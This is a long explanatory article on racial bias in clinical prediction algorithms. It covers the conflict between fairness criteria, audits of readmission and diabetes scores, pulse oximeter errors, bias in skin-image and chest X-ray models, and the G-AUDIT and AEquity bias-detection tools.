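The conflict first drew attention in criminal justice. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that scores defendants by their risk of reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS was nearly twice as likely to rate a Black defendant high risk as a White one. The developer, Northpointe, replied, also correctly, that a high rating was equally reliable for both groups. Among the 6,150 defendants Chouldechova analysed, 51% of the Black group and 39% of the White group reoffended. Chouldechova proved that with rates this different, a score that passes Northpointe's test must fail ProPublica's.

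An invented hospital shows how this happens. It serves two groups of 1,000 patients, with illness rates of 20% and 40%. Its software gives every patient a score of either 0.1 or 0.6, the scores are accurate in both groups, and the hospital flags everyone with 0.6. Let h be the number of patients in a group who score 0.6. Because 60% of them are ill, and 10% of the rest,

0.6h + 0.1(1,000 − h) = number of ill patients

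The first group has 200 ill patients, so h is 200. The second has 400, so h is 600.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients (score 0.6) | 200 | 600 |
| Ill patients among them | 120 | 360 |
| Unflagged patients (score 0.1) | 800 | 400 |
| Ill patients among them | 80 | 40 |
| False negative rate | 80 / 200 = 40% | 40 / 400 = 10% |
| False positive rate | 80 / 800 = 10% | 240 / 600 = 40% |

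The scores pass calibration and predictive parity but fail the other tests badly. The hospital misses sick members of the first group four times as often as sick members of the second, so the first group has a complaint if flagged patients receive something helpful, such as a nurse's visits. The hospital also flags healthy members of the second group four times as often as healthy members of the first, which gives the second group a complaint if being flagged leads to something unwelcome, such as a compulsory quarantine.

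The general rule comes from counting flagged patients. In a group of N people with illness rate p, the hospital correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) ill patients, where FNR is the false negative rate. For every ill patient it flags, it also flags (1 − PPV)/PPV well ones. Multiplying these two quantities and dividing by the number of well patients, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

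In the example, this is 0.25 × 0.67 × 0.6 = 10% for the first group and 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.9 = 40% for the second. If two groups have the same PPV but different illness rates, they can't also have both the same FNR and the same FPR, except in extreme cases such as a score that produces no false positives.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a version that needs no threshold. Instead of error rates they compared average scores, and required ill patients to have the same average in both groups and well patients likewise. The reasoning is short. If scores are calibrated in their stricter sense, the scores in a group add up to its number of ill patients. So if ill patients average x and well patients average y,

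p = px + (1 − p)y, and therefore y = (1 − x) × p/(1 − p)

Two groups can share the same x and y only if their illness rates are equal or the software predicts perfectly (x = 1 and y = 0). The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so a panel of doctors estimating each patient's risk would face the same conflict.

Summaries sometimes overstate the conflict between calibration and equal error rates. A well-calibrated model can have equal error rates at a single threshold even when illness rates differ, under conditions that Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) derive in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*. Paulus and Kent (2020) write that it never can in *Predictably unequal*, a guide to fairness in clinical prediction, but one of their own illustrations provides an example. In it, 20% of patients are ill in one group and 30% in the other, and a test is right about 80% of ill patients and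 80% of well patients in both. A positive result means a 50% chance of illness in the first group and about 63% in the second, and a negative result means about 6% and 10%. If a hospital uses these four percentages as scores and flags everyone above 40%, the scores are calibrated and the error rates are equal. However, flagged patients have a different chance of illness in each group, and the hospital has to know a patient's group to work out the score.

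### Error rates depend on who is ill, and how badly

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that unequal error rates are poor evidence of bias, because they arise whenever groups differ in risk, even if every person's score is exactly right. They would rather treat people with the same risk in the same way. Suppose that following up a flagged patient costs c and that catching an illness is worth b. Flagging a patient with risk r is worthwhile when rb is greater than c, or

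r > c/b

Race does not appear in this rule. If costs and benefits are the same for everyone, a single threshold gives each patient the best decision, though error rates will generally still differ between groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that the rule needs changing in some situations, such as when there isn't enough of a service for everyone who would benefit.

Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, applied a standard lung cancer risk tool to participants in a large US screening trial, using the recommended threshold of a 2% risk. The tool put 74% of Black participants above the threshold, 62% of White participants, 36% of Hispanic participants and 35% of Asian participants. Among participants with lung cancer, it missed 10% of the Black group, 13% of the White group, 28% of the Asian group and 44% of the Hispanic group. Coots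 and colleagues attribute the gaps to the groups' different spreads of risk, with more of the cancers in the Hispanic and Asian groups occurring in people whose estimated risk was low. This defence of the tool holds only if its risk estimates are accurate. If it underestimates Hispanic patients' risk, that error accounts for part of the 44%, and we can't tell how much from the false negative rate.

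Differences in severity can also cause a program to miss a larger share of ill patients in one racial group than in another, even if both groups have the same illness rate. For example, a program that detects 90% of severe cases and 50% of mild ones, whatever the patient's race, will miss 18% of ill patients in a group where 80% of cases are severe and 42% in a group where 20% are.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that whether to expect equal error rates depends on whether a model's inputs cause the illness or result from it. For example, smoking causes lung cancer. If one group smokes more, but equally heavy smokers have the same risk in both groups, the best possible model will be calibrated by race but usually have unequal error rates. Pneumonia, by contrast, causes fever and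 coughing. If pneumonia is more common in one group but looks the same in both, a model that uses only symptoms will have equal error rates even if it is a bad model, and an accurate one won't be calibrated by race. So whether or not an auditor finds a gap, they need some idea of how the illness works before calling the model fair or unfair.

### When the difference in illness is itself unjust

Critics of this argument accept its arithmetic but object to its starting point. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) argues that formal tests look only at the moment of decision and leave out the social conditions that made the groups different. Suppose the second group at the invented hospital is ill twice as often because its members live beside a busy road, in damp housing, far from a clinic. In a perfectly calibrated score, the effects of these conditions appear as a fact about each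 patient, and adjusting the formula would not change the conditions themselves.

Paulus and Kent trace the disagreement to two aims of anti-discrimination law. The first, anticlassification, is to stop decision-makers from treating individuals unfairly because of their race. The second, antisubordination, is to reduce inequality of status between groups. An unbiased decision can achieve the first aim without advancing the second.

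The criticism is a good reason to check more than accuracy, but it doesn't make equal error rates the right test. At the invented hospital, the group that suffered the injustice of bad housing has the lower false negative rate, so making the rates equal could mean finding fewer of its sick members. More nurses, or a lower threshold for everyone, would help that group more.

The criticism is stronger when a flag does harm. Paulus and Kent call a decision "polar" when patients would always prefer one end of the scale. Patients want a high score when it brings a scarce benefit, such as a transplant, and a low one when a high score leads to involuntary commitment or an investigation for child abuse. In an investigation, a 40% false positive rate would fall on healthy families in a group that has already been wronged, and accurate scores would do little to make up for that harm. Many medical decisions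 aren't polar. A patient deciding whether to have a scan wants the right answer, whether the score is high or low, and doesn't compete with anyone else for it.

Another reply is that the difference in illness rates may partly be an artefact of the records, and inaccurate illness rates can't justify unequal error rates. Doctors find more thyroid and breast cancer in affluent areas because they look harder for it there. Paulus and Kent warn that a model trained on diagnoses could therefore direct still more screening to people who already get plenty.

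### What audits have found

In two recent audits, the tests gave conflicting results. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (Wang, Weiner and colleagues, 2024) checked models that predict which patients will have an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days, using 10.6 million discharges in Maryland and Florida between 2016 and 2019. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a model that UC Davis Health, a Californian health system, uses to choose patients for care management. The model predicts emergency visits and unplanned hospital stays over the next 12 months, and the evaluation covered 114,311 people.

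The table gives results for a modified HOSPITAL score, which is one of the readmission models, and for hospital stays at UC Davis. The readmission model's values in the last column and the share flagged at UC Davis are approximate, calculated from the published rates.

| Audit and group | Had the outcome | Flagged | False negative rate | False positive rate | Flagged patients who had the outcome |
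|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland, White | 11% | 12% | 75% | 10% | 24% |
| Maryland, Black | 13% | 14% | 69% | 12% | 28% |
| Florida, White | 14% | 14% | 71% | 12% | 29% |
| Florida, Black | 17% | 18% | 59% | 14% | 38% |
| UC Davis, White | 4% | 9% | 61% | 7% | 20% |
| UC Davis, Black | 9% | 13% | 49% | 10% | 34% |

These results could be read as bias against either group, depending on the measure. The models missed a larger share of the White patients who later needed hospital care, which looks like bias against White patients. They also wrongly flagged a larger share of Black patients, which looks like wasted effort, or like bias against Black patients if a flag is unwelcome. Flagged Black patients were more likely to end up in hospital than flagged White patients, which suggests that Black patients had to be at higher risk to be flagged.

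Wang and colleagues warn against taking such figures at face value. Black patients in their data had more chronic illness, so reducing their "false positives" would take help away from sicker people. They suggest that White patients may use hospitals more readily, even when their risk is low, while some Black patients who should have returned never did. That may be true, but the difference in readmission rates can explain the direction of the gaps on its own. As in the worked example, the group with more readmissions had the lower false negative rate and the higher false positive rate.

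The gaps also varied between hospitals and were smaller where more of the patients were Black. The smaller gaps were not necessarily good news, because in Maryland hospitals where over 70% of patients were Black, readmission rates were higher than average for both races.

At UC Davis, Gupta and colleagues tested the model's calibration. It overestimated everyone's risk, because its developers had trained it on equal numbers of patients with and without a hospital visit, although few patients have one. But it overestimated Black patients' risk by less, so they had roughly 14% higher odds of a hospital stay than White patients with the same prediction. So the calibration test shows a bias against Black patients, while their lower false negative rate, 49% against 61% for White patients, appears to favour them. Calibration is the better guide for a programme that offers help, because a Black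 patient just below the cut-off tends to be at higher risk than a White patient with the same score. The health system kept its threshold and changed how it collected data and contacted patients. Gupta and colleagues write that their approach improved fairness, but they do not compare patients' health before and after.

An audit of diabetes scores found larger calibration errors. In *Assessing racial bias in type 2 diabetes risk prediction algorithms*, Cronjé, Katsiferis and colleagues (2023) calculated three scores for 9,987 adults surveyed between 1999 and 2010 in NHANES, a US national health survey. They compared the average predictions with the rates at which Black and White Americans developed diabetes over the next eight or nine years. For the 1999–2000 participants, the Framingham Offspring score predicted that 7% of White adults and 6% of Black adults would develop diabetes. The actual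 rates were 5% for White adults and 8% for Black adults.

The ARIC model overestimated risk for both races, by a factor of 2.31 for White adults and 1.22 for Black adults, even though race is one of its inputs. For the Prediabetes Risk Test, a screening questionnaire, the factors were 9.51 and 5.05. Large factors are expected from the questionnaire because it is meant to find people who may already have prediabetes or undiagnosed diabetes, so it flags far more people than will develop diabetes in eight years. The comparison between the races is more informative, and for both tools the White factor is about 1.9 times the Black one. A doctor who used a single cut-off would tend to refer White patients at a lower true risk than Black patients.

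Different illness rates can explain gaps in error rates, but not these gaps. The predictions for Black adults may have been low partly because the Black participants were about five years younger on average, while the diabetes rates that Cronjé and colleagues present are adjusted for age. Cronjé and colleagues also compared group averages rather than patients with the same score, so their audit is a weaker test of calibration than the one at UC Davis.

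### Carrying out an audit

Reporting guidelines such as TRIPOD+AI now require developers of clinical prediction models to address fairness, according to Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*. Several groups have published procedures for doing so. Wang and colleagues' 2022 checklist has 11 questions that run from the choice of label to the way staff use the score. Siddique, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Critical Appraisal for Racial and Ethnic Equity in Clinical Prediction Models Extension*, offer ten questions for people who review published models. Together with the audits above, they suggest this order of work:

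1. Write down the decision that the score will guide and what a flag brings to a patient. This determines which errors matter most.
2. Compare the label with the real goal, and consider whether it could mean different things in different groups. Hospital readmission, for example, measures use of care as well as illness.
3. Find out how the hospital recorded race, and whether race or any other input is missing more often for some groups.
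4. For each group, count the patients and the outcomes. Then calculate the share flagged, both error rates and the PPV, with confidence intervals.
5. Test calibration by plotting outcomes against scores for each group, or by fitting a regression.
6. Look for the cause of any gap. Pfohl and colleagues suggest reweighting the groups so that they have similar inputs before comparing them. It also helps to look at each hospital separately and to retrain the model on local data. In Florida, retraining cut the gap in false negative rates for a model from the federal agency that runs Medicare from 18 percentage points to 13.
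7. Check whom staff actually contact and enrol, and repeat the audit as the patients change.

The regression that Gupta and colleagues used for the fifth step can be written as

logit P(Y = 1) = a + b·logit(R) + c·G + d·G·logit(R)

where G is 1 for Black patients and 0 for White patients, R is a predicted probability, and logit(R) is the logarithm of R/(1 − R). If c and d are both zero, the score is calibrated by race. A positive c with d at zero means that Black patients have the outcome more often than White patients with the same score. If d isn't zero, the gap changes with the score.

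A checklist can't replace measuring a score's bias directly. Using their 2022 checklist, Wang and colleagues rated LACE and HOSPITAL as the most likely of four readmission models to introduce bias. When they measured the gaps between groups two years later, the modified HOSPITAL score had some of the smallest, although they tested only LACE and HOSPITAL from the original four.

### What an audit can miss

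An audit can compare only patients whose race is recorded. Gupta and colleagues started with 145,781 people and dropped 21.6% of them because a risk score, gender, race or neighbourhood measure was missing. The hospital had no race on record for 14,175 people, more than twice the number of Black patients in the analysis (6,207). They found no substantive differences between people with and without missing values, but they report that many patients of unknown race had conditions that made it hard to answer survey questions, and a care programme might particularly want to reach these patients. Pfohl and colleagues show that when illness or race affects who is in the data, comparisons between groups can be invalid unless the auditor knows how the selection worked. Reviewers of published models often can't check this. When Siddique and colleagues applied their questions to a widely used set of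 heart disease equations, they could not tell how much data was missing for each racial group because the developers had not reported it.

Bias is also hard to measure in small groups. The UC Davis data included 415 American Indian and Alaska Native patients, 8 of whom had an emergency visit. The model missed two of the eight, a false negative rate of 25%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 65%. Twenty-five patients had a hospital stay, and the interval for the false negative rate there runs from 31% to 72%. To estimate a false negative rate near 50% to within five percentage points, an auditor needs about 385 patients who had the outcome. If 6% of the group goes into hospital each year, that requires about 6,400 people. A single health system may never have that many, so it would have to pool its data with others or accept an imprecise estimate.

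A biased label is the hardest problem to detect, because every test in this section treats the label as the truth. Suppose doctors at the invented hospital diagnose only half of the 400 ill patients in the second group. The recorded illness rate there would be 20%, the same as in the first group, and software trained on these records could give both groups identical scores, with 200 patients in each at 0.6 and 800 at 0.1. Decision rates, error rates and calibration would then all be equal, although the second group had twice as much illness.

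To detect bias caused by missed diagnoses, an auditor needs a measure of illness that doesn't depend on access to a doctor. For diabetes, Coots and colleagues used later rounds of NHANES, a US health survey that includes a blood test. They counted participants as diabetic if the test showed diabetes, even if no doctor had diagnosed them.

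## Errors that enter through instruments, images and records

A blood test can reveal diabetes that doctors missed, but some medical measurements don't work equally well for everyone. Faults in the data can therefore make an algorithm treat racial groups unequally, even if its label is better chosen than the costs that Impact Pro predicted.

| Fault in the data | Example | Does more data of the same kind help? |
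|---|---|---|
| A measurement is less accurate for one group | A device overestimates blood oxygen in people with dark skin | No, because the new readings contain the same error |
| The data include too few members of a group | A collection of skin photographs shows mostly light skin | Yes, if the new data come from that group |
| The records miss more of a group's illness | People who never had a test count as healthy | No, someone has to test people whom doctors didn't test |

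Having too few patients from one group does damage because developers usually train a model to make its average error as small as possible. If Black patients make up 5% of the training data,

average error = 0.95 × error for other patients + 0.05 × error for Black patients

If Black patients make up 5% of the training data, a change that lowers the error by one percentage point for other patients and raises it by ten points for Black patients still improves the average by 0.45 points, so training will favour it. Having too few Black patients in the data can also mislead people who don't use AI. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (Kulkarni and Visweswaran, 2026), a review of AI in heart medicine, describes a genetic reference database with too few people of African ancestry. Harmless gene variants were classed as causes of cardiomyopathy, a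 disease of the heart muscle, because a variant that is common among healthy people of African ancestry looks rare, and therefore suspicious, in a database that includes few of them.

When doctors test one group less often, more of its illness goes unrecorded. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias in AI* (Chang et al., 2024) found that White emergency patients got several common blood tests slightly more often than Black patients with similar ages, complaints and urgency.

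### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter is a small device, usually clipped to a finger, that estimates oxygen saturation, the share of haemoglobin in arterial blood that is carrying oxygen. It shines red and infrared light through the finger. Haemoglobin with oxygen absorbs more of the infrared light, and haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs more of the red. Each heartbeat pushes fresh arterial blood into the finger, so the arteries produce the part of the signal that pulses, while skin, bone and veins absorb a roughly steady amount. The device calculates

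R = (pulsing red ÷ steady red) / (pulsing infrared ÷ steady infrared)

and converts R into a saturation with a curve that the manufacturer drew up by testing volunteers and measuring the oxygen in their blood directly. A common textbook approximation is saturation = 110 − 25R, in per cent.

Dividing by the steady light doesn't fully cancel the effect of skin pigment, though in theory it should, because pigment doesn't pulse. Melanin, the main skin pigment, absorbs more red light than infrared. This weakens the red signal, and because the device emits a band of red wavelengths, it can also alter the mix of light that reaches the blood. How much each effect matters is unsettled, and *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, says only that pigment "likely" changes the relationship between transmitted light and oxygen.

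Suppose a patient's true saturation is 87%, which corresponds to an R of 0.92 on the curve. If pigment lowers the measured R to 0.72, the device will show 92% and the patient will look safe. An error of that size is unusual, but a drop in R of just 0.04 raises the reading by one percentage point.

Sjoding and colleagues (2020), in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, compared oximeter readings with arterial blood samples taken within ten minutes of them. They counted how often the blood sample showed a saturation below 88% when the oximeter read between 92% and 96%, a discrepancy doctors call occult hypoxaemia. At the University of Michigan Hospital, it occurred in 11.7% of such readings from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. In older data from intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. Adjusting the Michigan figures for age, sex and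 the state of the patients' circulation barely changed them.

Later studies found the same pattern in other settings. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* reported it on the general wards of US veterans' hospitals, where patients are less ill than in intensive care. *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* (Fawzy, Wu and colleagues, 2023) covered 24,504 COVID-19 patients in a large hospital network. After adjustment, oximeters overestimated saturation by 0.93 percentage points more in Black patients than in White patients, and by 0.49 points more in Hispanic patients. Occult hypoxaemia appeared in 4.9% of paired measurements from Black patients and 3.5% from White patients. These percentages are lower than Sjoding's partly because Fawzy and colleagues divided by all paired measurements, not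 just those with an oximeter reading of 92% to 96%.

*Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* (Barker and Wilson, 2022), written by two Masimo executives, reports almost no racial gap in the company's own laboratory tests. The tests used 75 healthy volunteers whose oxygen was lowered in a controlled way, and the average error was −0.20 percentage points for Black volunteers and −0.05 for White volunteers. This doesn't contradict the hospital studies, which covered a mixture of devices and seriously ill patients. Those patients often had poor blood flow to the fingers, which also makes readings less accurate. Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, concluded in 2022 that weak blood flow and other factors explain some of the difference between patients with dark and light skin. Race is also only a rough stand-in for skin colour, so the hospital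 figures don't show how much of the gap is due to melanin.

### Delayed treatment, and the state of the rules

During the pandemic, doctors used an oxygen saturation below 94% to decide who should get remdesivir and dexamethasone. Fawzy and colleagues compared two groups of patients whose blood samples showed a saturation below 94%: those whose oximeters also read below 94%, and those whose oximeters read 94% or higher. The patients with misleadingly high readings waited a median of 7.3 hours for treatment, against 6.5 hours for the others. They were no more likely to die, but they had 2.4 times the odds of returning to hospital within 30 days, although the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 4.2.

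A falsely high reading appeared to do similar harm whatever the patient's race, but Black patients had 46% higher odds than White patients of having their need for treatment missed because of one. The study probably understates the problem, because it could include only patients who had a blood test, which gave doctors a chance to notice the error. However, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a review of the research, found too little evidence for firm conclusions about racial differences in the clinical effects.

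Since 2013, the FDA has recommended testing oximeters on people with a range of skin tones, but few manufacturers have reported doing so. A study described in Sleep Review found that only 25% of the summaries accompanying FDA clearances since 2016 contained any of 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour. The FDA's January 2025 draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, is much more specific. It recommends at least 150 healthy volunteers and 3,000 paired readings, with at least a quarter of the volunteers in each of three bands of skin tone. The average error should differ between any two bands by less than 3.5 percentage points when true saturation is 85% or below, and by less than 1.5 points when it is higher.

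Those limits are loose enough that a device could pass the test and still miss low oxygen more often in people with dark skin. Fawzy and colleagues measured an extra error of 0.93 points in Black patients, which is within both limits. However, they studied hospital patients grouped by race, while the test uses volunteers grouped by skin tone.

By October 2026 the guidance was still a draft. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that finalising it was a second-tier priority for the agency's 2027 fiscal year, which means the FDA will publish it only if resources permit. Even the final version won't be legally binding. ISO has already updated the international standard, *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), which it published in April. The standard now requires more participants, balanced across the range of skin pigmentation, and manufacturers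 must measure how much the error varies with pigmentation. In June Medtronic announced FDA clearance for a new oximeter system that it had studied in people of all skin tones, but hospitals will probably keep using older devices for years.

An algorithm that uses oximeter readings inherits their errors. Black patients with a displayed saturation of 93% have, on average, less oxygen in their blood than White patients with the same reading. If a hospital's warning system uses the reading as an input, Black patients will therefore tend to be sicker than White patients with the same score. If developers use a low reading as the label the algorithm learns to predict, the data will not record the cases the oximeter missed.

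### Skin images

Collections of skin photographs have historically contained few pictures of dark skin. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*, tested how this affects models that classify skin lesions as benign or malignant. They assembled 656 photographs from Stanford clinics, all with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses, and grouped them by the Fitzpatrick scale, from type I (the palest skin) to type VI (the darkest).

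The table gives each model's area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen malignant lesion above a randomly chosen benign one. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | Types I and II | Types V and VI |
|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| HAM10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

All three algorithms did worse on dark skin, where DeepDerm did no better than chance. On light skin, they also scored far below their original test results, so skin tone was only part of the problem. Further training on the new photographs closed the gap between light and dark skin, as you would expect if underrepresentation of dark skin had caused much of it.

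Adding photographs helps only if their labels are right. Developers often ask dermatologists to label pictures by eye, but Daneshjou and colleagues found that dermatologists were also less accurate on dark skin. A model trained on such labels can learn the doctors' mistakes.

An accurate model can also lead to unequal care because of how doctors use it. Groh and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, showed 364 photographs to 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors. Without help, the dermatologists diagnosed 38% correctly and the primary care doctors 19%, and both groups were four percentage points less accurate on dark skin. Suggestions from a model designed to be fair across skin tones raised both groups' accuracy by more than a third, but the accuracy gap between light and dark skin widened among primary care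 doctors.

Newer models can close the gap in their own accuracy between light and dark skin if developers train them on enough well-labelled pictures of dark skin, but a newer design alone does not guarantee it. A clinic choosing a product would need its results by skin tone, ideally from tests with the clinic's own doctors using it.

### Missed illness on chest X-rays

With X-rays, researchers disagree about whether the models or the tests are at fault. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs in under-served patient populations*, trained models on three public collections totalling about 700,000 images. They counted how often a model returned "no finding" for a patient who had something wrong, a mistake that could send a sick person to the back of the queue.

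In the one collection that recorded race, the models missed illness more often in Black and Hispanic patients than in White patients. They also missed it more often in women, patients under 20 and people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. They missed it even more often in some people who belonged to more than one of these groups, such as Hispanic women.

The models flagged healthy patients as ill less often in the groups where they missed more illness. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as a sign that the models were biased towards calling underserved patients healthy, since random errors in the labels should raise both kinds of mistake. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) offered other possible explanations in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning algorithms*. Software had produced the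 labels from radiologists' written reports, and its mistakes might differ between groups. The groups also differed in age and illness rate, and a difference in illness rate alone can give one group more missed cases and fewer false alarms.

Later evidence supports the critics' point about case mix more than their point about labels. Glocker and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, resampled the test data so that the racial groups had similar ages and illness rates. This removed only part of the gap in error rates. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), who developed the AEquity method, cite an earlier check in which wrong "no finding" labels were about as common in every racial group. These errors were more common in patients over 80, so age could still distort the comparison. On this evidence, the models did miss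 illness more often in Black patients at the chosen threshold, and differences between the patients account for some of this.

The problem persists in newer models. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested models that learn from X-rays paired with written reports and match radiologists in overall accuracy. Across five collections from several countries, the models missed illness in groups such as Black patients and women more often than board-certified radiologists did, and they did particularly badly for Black women. The radiologists and models judged the same patients, so a difference in case mix can't explain the models' larger gap between groups.

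### Reading race from a scan

Gichoya and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that ordinary image-recognition models can tell a patient's race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists can't do. The researchers trained models on scans labelled with patients' self-reported race, then tested them on scans from other sources. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

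The researchers looked for a simple explanation but found none. Body mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses did so with an AUC of 0.61. The models could predict race from many different parts of the image, and even from X-rays filtered so heavily that a person could no longer recognise a chest. According to Kulkarni and Visweswaran, models can also detect race from electrocardiograms, the tracings of the heart's electrical activity.

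Some of the information about race in X-rays may come from how hospitals take them. In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays and mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias*, Lotter (2024) found that technical settings, such as image processing, affected models' predictions of race. For instance, if one group more often has its X-rays taken in bed with a portable machine, the type of image gives some information about race. Lotter then set a separate threshold for each X-ray view, without using patients' race, and the racial gap in missed illness shrank.

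Deleting the race column from a spreadsheet therefore doesn't make an imaging model race-blind, because the information is still in the pixels. Radiologists can't see that signal themselves, so a hospital can't rely on them to notice when a model is using race. The only practical safeguard is to compare the model's results by race, which requires keeping race in the records used for auditing.

The finding doesn't mean that race is a biological category, since a model can learn to predict a social label from any mixture of body shape, living conditions and camera settings that correlates with it. It also doesn't mean that a model trained to find pneumonia uses race to do so. A model that can learn to recognise race when trained to may ignore the signal when it has a different task. Glocker and colleagues make this point about a common test, in which researchers retrain the last layer of a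 disease model to predict race. Success shows that the model contains information about race, but not that its diagnoses depend on that information.

Removing every trace of race from an image might not be desirable. If the features that reveal race overlap with those that reveal disease, removing them could make diagnoses worse for everyone. And if a model misses illness because a group's labels are wrong, removing the race signal won't correct that.

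### Looking for shortcuts before training

A model may learn to use race, or any other characteristic, as a shortcut when the characteristic can be read from the data and helps to predict the label. G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the FDA, measures both conditions, which Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) call "detectability" and "utility" in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*. The tool checks datasets, so developers can use it before training a model. It works on images, text and tables of numbers. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reported the study's publication in July 2026.

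Drenkow and colleagues ran it on a widely used collection of 25,331 skin images, in which the label was whether the lesion was malignant.

| Characteristic | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Age of the patient | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The height of an image can reveal which camera or clinic it came from, even though it has nothing to do with cancer. If one clinic contributed mostly malignant lesions, a model could score well by recognising the clinic. The researchers had resized all the images to the same size, yet the tool could still work out their original height. They estimate that, in a bad case, a model relying on such a shortcut could lose about 0.2 of its AUC where the shortcut no longer holds.

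Skin colour scored zero for utility, so using it as a shortcut would not help a model in this collection. The score does not show that models work equally well on dark skin. Skin colour could also score zero in a collection with too few dark-skinned patients for models to learn from.

The tool's results on doctors' notes are another reason to interpret a low score for race carefully. The task was to recognise language that stigmatises patients, for example by casting doubt on what they say. In two of the three versions of the task, medical specialty had higher utility than race or sex, so a model would be more likely to use specialty as a shortcut. But about 95% of the paediatric patients in the data were Black, so a model that treated paediatric notes differently would treat Black patients differently without using race directly.

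In a third test, on 34,386 intensive care records, many of the most detectable characteristics were missing values, such as an absent temperature reading. Missing values often reflect staff decisions, and a model can learn from those decisions as easily as from the patient's condition. G-AUDIT can identify such patterns, but an expert has to decide whether they are harmless. Like an audit of a finished score, it also does not check the label itself.

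### Measuring how hard each group is to learn

AEquity addresses a different question: whether a model needs more data from one group than from another to learn the same task. It can do this with a small sample. For chest X-rays, Gulamali and colleagues used 1,024 images, half from Black patients and half from White patients. The method has four steps:

1. Pass the images through an existing model, which turns each one into a list of numbers.
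2. Train a small network, called an autoencoder, to compress those numbers and then reconstruct them. Do this for Black patients, for White patients and for both together.
3. Record how the reconstruction error falls as the number of images grows, and fit a curve to it.
4. From the way the curve bends, estimate how many images the model needs. AEquity reports this as a logarithm to base 2, so a score one unit higher means twice as many images.

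Developers then compare the scores. If the combined data score no higher than the separate groups, one group probably has too few images, and using equal numbers from each should fix the problem. If the combined data score higher, the groups' data differ in a more complicated way, and Gulamali and colleagues recommend collecting new data mainly from the disadvantaged group. A large difference between the groups' scores for the same label suggests that the label may mean different things in each. In the health care claims data from the 2019 study, the scores of high-risk Black and White patients differed by 0.47 when the label was total cost, equivalent to needing about 39% more data for one group. When the label was chronic conditions, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

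Gulamali and colleagues report that following AEquity's recommendations reduced the racial gap in AUC for nine X-ray findings by 29% to 96.5%. The outcomes differed greatly in ways these percentages don't reflect, as four of the findings show.

| Finding | White patients, before and after | Black patients, before and after | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 0.69, 0.70 | 0.64, 0.69 | 91% |
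| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 0.73, 0.73 | 0.68, 0.70 | 49% |
| Pneumonia | 0.67, 0.65 | 0.64, 0.64 | 60% |
| Consolidation (fluid-filled lung tissue) | 0.67, 0.63 | 0.65, 0.61 | 29% |

For atelectasis and pneumothorax, the model improved for Black patients without getting worse for White patients. For pneumonia, the gap shrank because the model got worse for White patients, with no gain for Black patients. Narrowing a gap this way is called levelling down. For consolidation, the model got worse for both groups.

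The improvements were smaller with a larger, more accurate model, a vision transformer with 86 million parameters. For four of the nine findings, AEquity recommended keeping the existing mix of patients, so nothing changed. The clearest improvement was for pneumonia, where the AUC for Black patients rose from 0.771 to 0.784 and White patients' results stayed the same. For pneumothorax, the larger model began with an AUC of 0.818 for White patients and 0.744 for Black patients, a wider gap than the smaller model's, and the new data barely reduced it.

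AEquity can't identify why a group's data is harder to learn from. A model might need a larger sample of Black patients because their illnesses are more varied, their records contain more mistakes, or a device measures them less accurately. Collecting more data could help in the first case, but developers would need to correct the records in the second and replace the device in the third.

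## Race adjustment in kidney, lung and other clinical equations

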